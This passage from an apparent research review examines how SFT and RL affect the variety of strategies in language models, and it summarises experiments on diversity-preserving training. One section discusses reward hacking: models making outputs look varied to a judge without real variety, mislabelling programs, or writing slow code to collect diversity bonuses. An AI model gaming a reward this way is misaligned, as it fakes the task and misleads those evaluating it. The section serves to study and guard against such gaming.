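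In the biological models, RL may have raised OOD accuracy above its SFT peak, not just restored it. Fesser and colleagues divided eight passes through the DNA and RNA data between SFT and RL. One to three passes of SFT followed by RL generally gave the best OOD accuracy. On DNA it reached about 78%, compared with 71% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma after eight passes of SFT alone. RL alone did worse than the mixed schedules. The 78% is higher than the peak of about 73% in the earlier SFT runs, although the two experiments used different numbers of examples. An RL pass also takes more computation than an SFT pass, because the model writes several attempts at each problem.

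Fesser and colleagues' longer RL runs are harder to interpret. On the DNA task, they report that OOD accuracy rose by about 5 points, but they describe this as a rise over the course of the RL runs, not over the SFT model. On the RNA task, the smallest model's accuracy dropped when RL began, so part of its later rise made up for that drop. The runs started from strong SFT checkpoints, after four or eight passes, so they do not test whether RL can rescue a badly overfitted model.

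To find what changes inside the models, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into a set of directions (its singular vectors) and the strength of each direction (its singular values). SFT and RL rotated the directions but hardly changed the strengths. Restoring the earlier directions had a large effect on accuracy. Restoring the earlier strengths had almost none, but this was close to inevitable because the strengths had hardly changed. In a more informative experiment, they blocked SFT updates along the leading directions. This raised average OOD accuracy over the last five checkpoints of a GeneralPoints run from 5.7% to 8.5%, without lowering accuracy under the training rule. The effect is small, and Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary.

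### Which stage makes answers less varied

Neither group measured whether the recovered models could solve a problem in more than one way. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They track how varied the answers are throughout the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage.

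Olmo 3 has three lines of post-training. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained with SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. RL-Zero models are trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and programming to summaries and stories. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how each stage changed it, as a percentage of the base model's level.

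| | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of diversity in both of the full recipes, but the Instruct figure also reflects an earlier round of SFT. Instruct SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another.

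Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to where the examples came from. Two teacher models wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but the Instruct examples also left out the reasoning and added new kinds of task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

How much RL narrows a model also depends on how much diversity remains after the earlier stages. On GSM8K, the Instruct model's average distance between answers fell from 0.141 before RL to 0.078 after it, a drop equal to 37% of the base model's level. The Think model's average distance was already down to 0.052 before RL and was 0.051 after it. The small average effect of RL in the table therefore hides a large effect on the kind of task whose answers can be checked automatically during RL.

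The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Direct RL had hardly changed their accuracy in this test, so the 93% figure for their variety is weak evidence that RL preserves variety when it makes a model much more accurate.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of correct answer

A model that stops making mistakes will look less varied even if its correct answers stay the same. To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If diversity falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, they count 60% of the loss as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

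| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On mathematics, improved accuracy accounts for more than a third of the apparent collapse in variety. The rest is a real reduction, although the base model's answers were not very varied to begin with. Its correct GSM8K answers were about as varied as 1.7 completely different answers, and for the final models this figure fell to between 1.3 and 1.6.

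The method affects these shares in two ways. It counts only problems with at least two correct answers, so the post-trained models' averages include harder problems that the base model rarely solved. It also uses text embeddings, which may miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the Think model's correct HumanEval programs really are similar in structure. They cite a score of 0.53, against 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but the 0.89 comes from MBPP, a different benchmark.

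They also tested whether writing out reasoning causes the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They conclude that this did not restore diversity on any of the tasks. Their mathematics results support that conclusion, but their summarisation results do not. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality fell sharply without the reasoning, though, so the extra variety may have had little value.

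Karouzos and colleagues also argue that majority voting, which picks the most common of 16 answers, helps more when a model's correct solutions are varied. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning had about the same accuracy (49%), but voting added 15% for the RL-Zero model and 7% for the Think model. This result does not show that the RL-Zero model had more strategies, because all correct solutions to an algebra problem count towards the same answer, whichever method they use. The benefit of voting depends on how often the model is right on each problem and how varied its wrong answers are.

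These figures describe final answers on ordinary test problems. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring, so a Think model could reason in several ways and still appear to have lost variety. They did not test whether the models with less varied answers failed more often in new settings.

### What RL can do with the strategies it receives

*Select and Improve*, introduced earlier for its finding that models with only one strategy plateau during RL, shows more directly what SFT passes on to RL. Its experiments use arithmetic with 11 numbers written in unfamiliar symbols, which keeps Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from relying on arithmetic it has already learned. The model must either apply a list of operations to a starting number (an evaluation problem) or find the starting number from the result (an inversion problem).

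Forward and backward reasoning can each, in principle, solve both inversion and evaluation problems. For example, an inversion problem might be to find the number x that gives 4 when you add 3 and then double the result, keeping only remainders after division by 11. To reason forward, you write the equation 2x + 6 = 4 and solve it. To reason backward, you undo the doubling to get 2, then subtract 3 to get −1, which is 10 in this system. Backward reasoning is simpler here, but forward reasoning is simpler for evaluation problems.

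The SFT examples had two to five operations and showed forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random choice between them. The models then trained with GRPO on problems of the same length or on longer ones. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations, averaged over three seeds.

| Strategies taught in SFT | Problems | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
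|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

Guessing among 11 numbers would give 9% accuracy, so the models with one strategy were close to guessing on the problems that did not suit it, both before and after RL. Most of their rare rewards on these problems may have come from luck, which gives RL nothing consistent to reinforce.

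After SFT, the models trained on both strategies had a different weakness. They picked a strategy at random and often picked the harder one. RL taught them to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 steps. They took longer to learn to carry out long calculations, and learned this only when the training problems were long. The models trained on both strategies were less accurate after SFT than those trained on forward reasoning alone (47.0% against 57.0% over all problems), but far more accurate after RL (95.7% against 58.3%). A developer who chose the SFT checkpoint with the higher accuracy would therefore have ended up with the less accurate model after RL.

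The model kept using the less common strategy during RL when some problems needed it. In runs where only 10% of the training problems were inversions, it still used backward reasoning on about 10% of its attempts and reached near-perfect accuracy. The drift towards the more likely solution described earlier occurs when two strategies work equally well on the same problem, whereas here each strategy earns more reward on its own type of problem.

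Even so, the outcome depended on the training settings. In three of four configurations, a learning rate five times higher reduced the final reward of models taught both strategies from 96% to 98% down to 51% to 54%, about what models with one strategy earned. These models may have lost a strategy, but *Select and Improve* does not report which strategies they used.

The experiments also don't show whether a model can switch strategies when the one it chose fails. After RL, a model reasons forwards on evaluation problems because this works best. Making forward reasoning impossible on those problems would test whether the model can still reason backwards there. Without such a test, we know that the model retains both strategies, but not whether it can use one in place of the other.

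Skills also need a foundation in the SFT data. Models that saw chains of two short problems during SFT learned to solve chains of three to five during RL. When the SFT data contained no chains, RL brought no improvement, although the models could solve each problem separately. However, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that RL built new shortcuts from single steps, so RL is not always limited to strategies that SFT has demonstrated.

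Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, apply the same idea to agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They propose that pre-training and SFT supply skills, such as running a test program, while RL mainly shapes how an agent combines them. For example, the agent might inspect files before acting or check a result before declaring the task finished. On this view, a weaker model needs SFT on data covering a broad range of skills before RL, while a stronger model that already has those skills can go straight to RL.

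To test their explanation, Yao and colleagues tried to predict from a record of an agent's actions whether it had succeeded. They scored the predictions by how often a successful attempt ranked above a failed one, where chance is 0.5. Predictions based on patterns of behaviour scored 0.64 after SFT and 0.74 after RL, while those based on the presence of individual skills scored only about 0.55. Progress on a task may partly cause these patterns, because an agent that is close to finishing has more opportunity to check its work. A broad range of skills also differs from the variety of strategies in the arithmetic experiments. It lets an agent attempt more kinds of task, which could improve its OOD scores even if it knows only one way to do each.

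## Training methods that preserve several strategies

In theory, accuracy and variety can rise together. Ideal RL with a KL penalty makes correct solutions more likely without changing the ratios between their probabilities, so the loss of variety seen in practice may come from how models are trained rather than from higher accuracy itself. Researchers have tried to prevent this loss by changing the demonstrations used in SFT, the rewards used in RL, and the attempts a model samples or replays during RL.

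### Demonstrations with varied reasoning

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether more varied SFT solutions improve results after RL. They first used the number of teacher models as a rough measure of variety, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on the same number of puzzle solutions from either one teacher or twelve. They then applied RL on Enigmata, a different collection of puzzles. Pass@64 on 486 new puzzles was about 18 percentage points higher with twelve teachers than with one. About a quarter of these puzzles seem to come from families the model practised during RL, so the test was only partly OOD.

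The advantage also appeared on OMEGA's compositional problems, which combine skills practised separately. After RL on OMEGA's training set, pass@64 for Qwen3-1.7B was 37.4% with one teacher, 48.3% with two and 46.4% with five, so the choice of teachers matters as well as their number. The group of twelve also included models much larger than the single teacher, and these larger models may have written better solutions as well as more varied ones.

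Zhang, Wu and Li then selected varied solutions directly. A program split each solution into steps and labelled them by type, such as calculating, checking or backtracking. It recorded how often each type occurred and which types followed one another, grouped solutions with similar records, and picked solutions from each group whose records were far apart. For comparison, the researchers built a set of the same size from the most typical solutions in the same pool.

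After the same RL, an OLMo3-7B model fine-tuned on the varied set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the other model on puzzle types that appeared in RL but not in SFT. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, while the other model solved only 53 that it missed. Varied selection also raised average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points when a single model wrote all the candidate solutions.

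These gains overstate the practical benefit because the comparison is with training on the most typical solutions, which nobody would normally choose. The varied and typical sets also contained different problems, so some of the gain may come from a wider range of tasks. On three public datasets, the method improved average scores by a relative 1.2% to 10.8% over random selection and four other selection methods.

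The method took three hours on one CPU node to select from about 2.1 million solutions, while methods that pass every solution through a language model needed 64 to 232 GPU-hours. Models trained on the varied set also did better on OMEGA's transformative problems, where familiar methods fail or become impractical. However, those models had not trained on the matching OMEGA problems, so the test does not show whether they kept an alternative to a strategy that training had favoured.

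A model can also generate varied demonstrations for itself. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to plan several approaches to a programming problem before solving it. In one version, called GROOT, the model builds a tree of decisions and follows different branches. In the other, it lists approaches with estimated probabilities. The model then receives each approach in a separate prompt, with instructions to write a solution as if it had thought of the approach itself. The only extra computation is one planning call per problem.

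The researchers trained on problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, and tested on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks. The table gives averages over those two benchmarks.

| Solutions used for SFT, four attempts per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 0.2% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Correct ordinary attempts | 0.2% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
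| Correct attempts, approaches from a tree | 1.4% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Correct attempts, approaches from a list | 1.8% | 17.5% | 16.0% |

Planning also produced more correct solutions to train on. With four attempts per problem, the tree version solved 155 of 1,833 training problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42. To test whether this explained the gain, Gurung and colleagues trained other models only on incorrect attempts. Pass@64 still reached 12.8% with the tree and 14.8% with the list, compared with 7.9% for SFT on correct solutions from 64 ordinary attempts at a higher temperature. The number of correct solutions therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

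Longer reasoning may explain some of the list version's advantage. Doubling the limit on answer length raised its pass@64 from 17.5% to 22.8%, but raised that of the model trained on ordinary attempts only from 5.2% to 5.8%. The advantage after RL appeared only with the Qwen model. Nemotron models reached similar final scores whatever their SFT data, although those trained on varied approaches reached them sooner.

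This test comes closer than most to requiring a new strategy, because the original model's usual attempts nearly always failed. But a model could also succeed by carrying out its usual approach more carefully, and the researchers did not count the strategies the trained models used.

### Rewards for coverage

Ordinary GRPO keeps reinforcing a problem until every attempt succeeds. Pass@k training, which Chen, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead gives rewards to sets of k attempts. A set earns 1 if it contains at least one correct attempt and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group has n rollouts, of which w are wrong. Averaged over every possible set of k rollouts, the reward is

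M = 1 − C(w, k) / C(n, k)

and its standard deviation is S = √(M(1 − M)). A rollout's advantage compares the sets that contain it with this average:

correct rollout: A = (1 − M) / S

wrong rollout: A = [1 − C(w−1, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1) − M] / S

MaxRL, a related method from 2026, keeps individual rewards but divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / mean(r)

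The table gives the advantage of each correct rollout in a group of eight.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO | Pass@4 training | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.14 |

When a problem has five or more correct rollouts, every set of four contains a success, so pass@4 training stops on that problem. MaxRL continues to train on it, but gives relatively more weight to problems the model rarely solves. Neither method needs extra rollouts.

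Both methods can protect an alternative strategy indirectly. In the softmax model described earlier, strategy B loses most of its probability after accuracy passes about 88%, and in that range these methods update the model less strongly than GRPO does. But neither method distinguishes B from A, so a model that solves a problem with one strategy earns the same reward as a model that solves it equally often with three.

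Results for MaxRL fit this account. In *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026), models trained with MaxRL to write database queries kept the base model's coverage, while those trained with GRPO lost some of it. With 128 attempts per question, the MaxRL model also produced about twice as many different correct strategies as the GRPO model, but fewer than a model trained with a method designed to preserve variety.

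### Rewards for uncommon correct solutions

A reward can also favour rare strategies directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, did this for optimisation problems such as planning delivery routes. Their model first chooses between a commercial solver, an exact algorithm and a heuristic search, and then writes a program. If N rollouts in a group are correct and a share pₛ of them use strategy s, each of those using s earns a bonus of

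−log pₛ / log N

Wrong solutions earn no bonus. A second bonus goes to correct programs whose running time is unusual among those that use the same strategy. The total diversity reward is 0.7 times the first bonus plus 0.3 times the second.

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, seven with the solver and one with a heuristic. The strategy bonus is 0.06 for each solver solution and 1 for the heuristic one. Without the bonus, every GRPO advantage would be zero. With it, ignoring running times, the heuristic solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each solver solution gets −0.38. These values do not depend on the size of the bonus, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four solutions used each strategy, the bonuses would be equal and all advantages would be zero.

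Correctness has more effect on the advantages when some rollouts fail. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' scheme, a correct program earns 5 points before any bonus, and a program that runs but gives a wrong answer typically earns 2. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, three succeed with the solver, one succeeds with a heuristic and four give wrong answers. The advantages are then +0.91 for the solver, +1.25 for the heuristic and −0.99 for the wrong answers. Training therefore reinforces both successful strategies, and the bonus gives the rarer one the larger advantage.

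The researchers tested the bonuses on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using the same problems and GRPO settings each time. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.9% | 48.7% |
| Correctness reward only | 42.6% | 58.5% |
| With bonus for uncommon strategies | 44.0% | 61.5% |
| With bonus for unusual running times | 44.4% | 59.0% |
| With both bonuses | 45.6% | 62.3% |

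The gain in pass@8 is more convincing than the gain in pass@1. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied the balance between the bonuses, pass@8 stayed between 60.9% and 62.3% as long as the strategy bonus had some weight. Pass@1 moved between 43.0% and 45.6% without a clear pattern. Its lowest value was barely above the score for ordinary RL, but this still means that rewarding variety did not lower accuracy.

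The method needs no extra rollouts, but someone has to define the strategies and write a program to recognise them. On MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark that tested a shift from short written problems to industrial ones with data in separate files, the two bonuses raised pass@8 from 29.1% to 33.2%. Larger problems may favour different strategies, but the benchmark did not block the model's usual strategy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues blocked familiar routes in their graph task, where GRPO with a diversity reward outperformed ordinary GRPO.

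### When a model exploits the diversity measure

A diversity reward can fail if a model learns to make its outputs look varied without using different strategies. This happened in the experiment described earlier, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues rewarded variety as counted by a language-model judge.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply a quality score by a diversity score, so an answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, however unusual it is. But a model can still increase its reward for a correct answer by exploiting the diversity score.

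Zhang, Liu and colleagues anticipated that a model could exploit their rewards by labelling an ordinary solver program as a heuristic. They therefore use a set of rules to compare the label with the program, and withhold the bonus if the two don't match. But the rules rely partly on keywords, so an exact search that contains the phrase "simulated annealing" might still pass as a heuristic.

A model could also earn the running-time bonus by writing needlessly slow programs. The researchers reran the programs and found no sign of this. On MIPLIB-NL, 90% of the trained model's correct programs finished within 84.5 seconds, compared with 150.4 seconds for the model before RL.

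A diversity measure can also fail to help because it is too weak or too loosely related to strategies. SetPO rewards rollouts that make a group's text embeddings more varied, but in the database experiment by Moussa and colleagues, its coverage was about as low as ordinary GRPO's. The diversity bonus had a small weight in that experiment, so the result does not show that the model exploited it.

### Sampling temperature matched to difficulty

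GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout in a group fails. Oh and colleagues try to avoid this by sampling more randomly on hard problems, a method they call posterior-tempered group sampling. For each problem, they keep running counts of successes and failures and use them to draw an estimate p of the model's success rate. The temperature for the next group of rollouts is

T = τ^h

where h = (q − p)/q if p is at most q, and h = (q − p)/(1 − q) if p is higher. Here q is a target success rate, which rises from 25% to 50% during training, and τ is between 1.2 and 1.5. With τ = 1.5 and q = 50%, a problem with an estimated success rate of 10% gets a temperature of 1.38, and one at 90% gets 0.72.

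Higher temperatures help only if they make success more likely. If they raise the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 34%. If they make the model's attempts incoherent, that chance falls. In a check with PPO, Oh and colleagues found that adaptive temperatures left fewer problems without any success than a fixed temperature did.

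The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the two grid puzzles described earlier, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Sokoban: pass@1 | Sokoban: pass@128 | FrozenLake: pass@1 | FrozenLake: pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed temperature | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO, fixed temperature | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
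| GRPO, adaptive temperature | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

Adaptive temperatures improved accuracy and coverage in every comparison, and lowered the sharpening tax, without extra rollouts. Some of the trade-off under ordinary RL was therefore avoidable. Coverage still remained below its pre-RL levels of 76.6% on Sokoban and 89.1% on FrozenLake. The test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles, and the researchers did not count strategies, so these results do not show whether the models could still succeed if their usual approach failed.

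### Replaying different correct solutions

GRPO cannot reinforce a strategy that has stopped appearing in a model's rollouts. EliteReplay (Moussa et al., October 2026) addresses this by storing different correct solutions before RL and continuing to train on them throughout RL.

The researchers tested it on writing SQL, a language for querying databases. Many questions have several correct queries. To find the city with the most customers, for example, a query can sort the cities by number of customers and take the top one, or compute the highest number and look up the city that has it.

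To build the archive, Qwen3.5-4B-Base writes eight queries for each of 1,000 questions about real databases, taken from the BIRD collection. Only queries that return the reference result are kept. A second language model lists 24 general approaches and labels each query with one of them. Each query is then placed in a cell based on its label and its structure, such as whether it joins tables, and only the shortest query in each cell is kept.

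The base model then tries to fill empty cells. It receives a question, an approach missing from the archive and, where possible, a correct query that uses a different approach. Another 64 attempts per question raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. The researchers chose 1,500 of the archived queries for training.

During RL, the model trains on its own rollouts with GRPO and on archived queries with the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over each query's tokens:

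L = 0.95 × L(GRPO) + 0.05 × L(replay)

Building the archive took 72,000 attempts, about 70% as many as the 102,400 rollouts used in RL. It also required labelling by the second model. Once training is finished, the trained model can be run without the archive or the labelling model.

Moussa and colleagues compared EliteReplay with GRPO, MaxRL, SetPO and a method that uses a KL penalty to preserve answers to problems the base model already solves reliably. They also tested versions of EliteReplay that left out parts of the method. They trained all models on the same 5,000 BIRD questions and identified each query's strategy by analysing its syntax. The table gives results for new BIRD questions, with 128 attempts at each.

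| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Correct strategies per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52–56% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 52–56% | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| SFT on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Training on varied queries before GRPO did not prevent narrowing, as the resulting model used no more strategies than one trained with GRPO alone. In the arithmetic experiments in *Select and Improve*, by contrast, two strategies survived RL because each worked better on a different type of problem. In SQL, several strategies often work equally well on the same question, and RL then tends to concentrate on the most likely one. Varied demonstrations can therefore help a model find more solutions during RL without ensuring that it keeps using several of them.

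Most of the benefit came from replay itself. Replaying ordinary correct samples raised the number of strategies from 3.0 to 7.4, and searching for different ones raised it to 9.1. Both archives took the same number of attempts to build, so the second increase did not come from more sampling.

EliteReplay doubled the base model's pass@1 of 25.3% and slightly exceeded its pass@128 of 73.6%, so accuracy and variety can both be high after RL. Some trade-off remained, as EliteReplay scored 4.4 points lower on pass@1 than SFT followed by GRPO, and giving the archive more weight lowered its pass@1 further.

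Queries that differ only slightly can also count as separate strategies. For example, on a question about the away team that scored the most goals, one query selected the matches with the maximum score, and another did the same but kept only the first result. A query also counts as correct if it returns the right result on the test database, even if it would fail on another. Such accidental successes can inflate the strategy counts of models that write more varied queries.

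The OOD test used Spider, a set of questions about databases absent from training. EliteReplay reached 78.6% at pass@1 and 93.2% at pass@128, while the four other methods reached at most 76.2% and 86.9%. It also found 9.4 strategies per question, compared with at most 5.3 for the others. On questions where the base model had used at least two correct strategies, EliteReplay still produced 60% of those strategies, while the other methods produced 30–37%. Here, greater variety came with higher accuracy on new problems. But the model's usual kinds of query still worked on Spider, so it did not need to switch strategies.

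Ambiguous questions test more directly whether training preserves alternatives. AmbiQT contains questions with two valid interpretations. For example, "Return the average earnings across all poker players" can mean calculating an average from individual earnings or retrieving one already stored in the database. Moussa and colleagues measured how often 128 attempts included a correct query for each interpretation.

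| Model | Both interpretations covered |
|---|---|
| Base model | 37.0% |
| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best of the other three methods | 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |

A model that covers only one interpretation will fail whenever the user means the other, so the loss of coverage under GRPO matters in practice. EliteReplay avoided much of this loss but still covered fewer questions than the base model. However, AmbiQT tests alternative interpretations of a question, not alternative ways of answering it. A more direct test would forbid a query structure the model normally uses, such as a join, on questions it could answer with a subquery.
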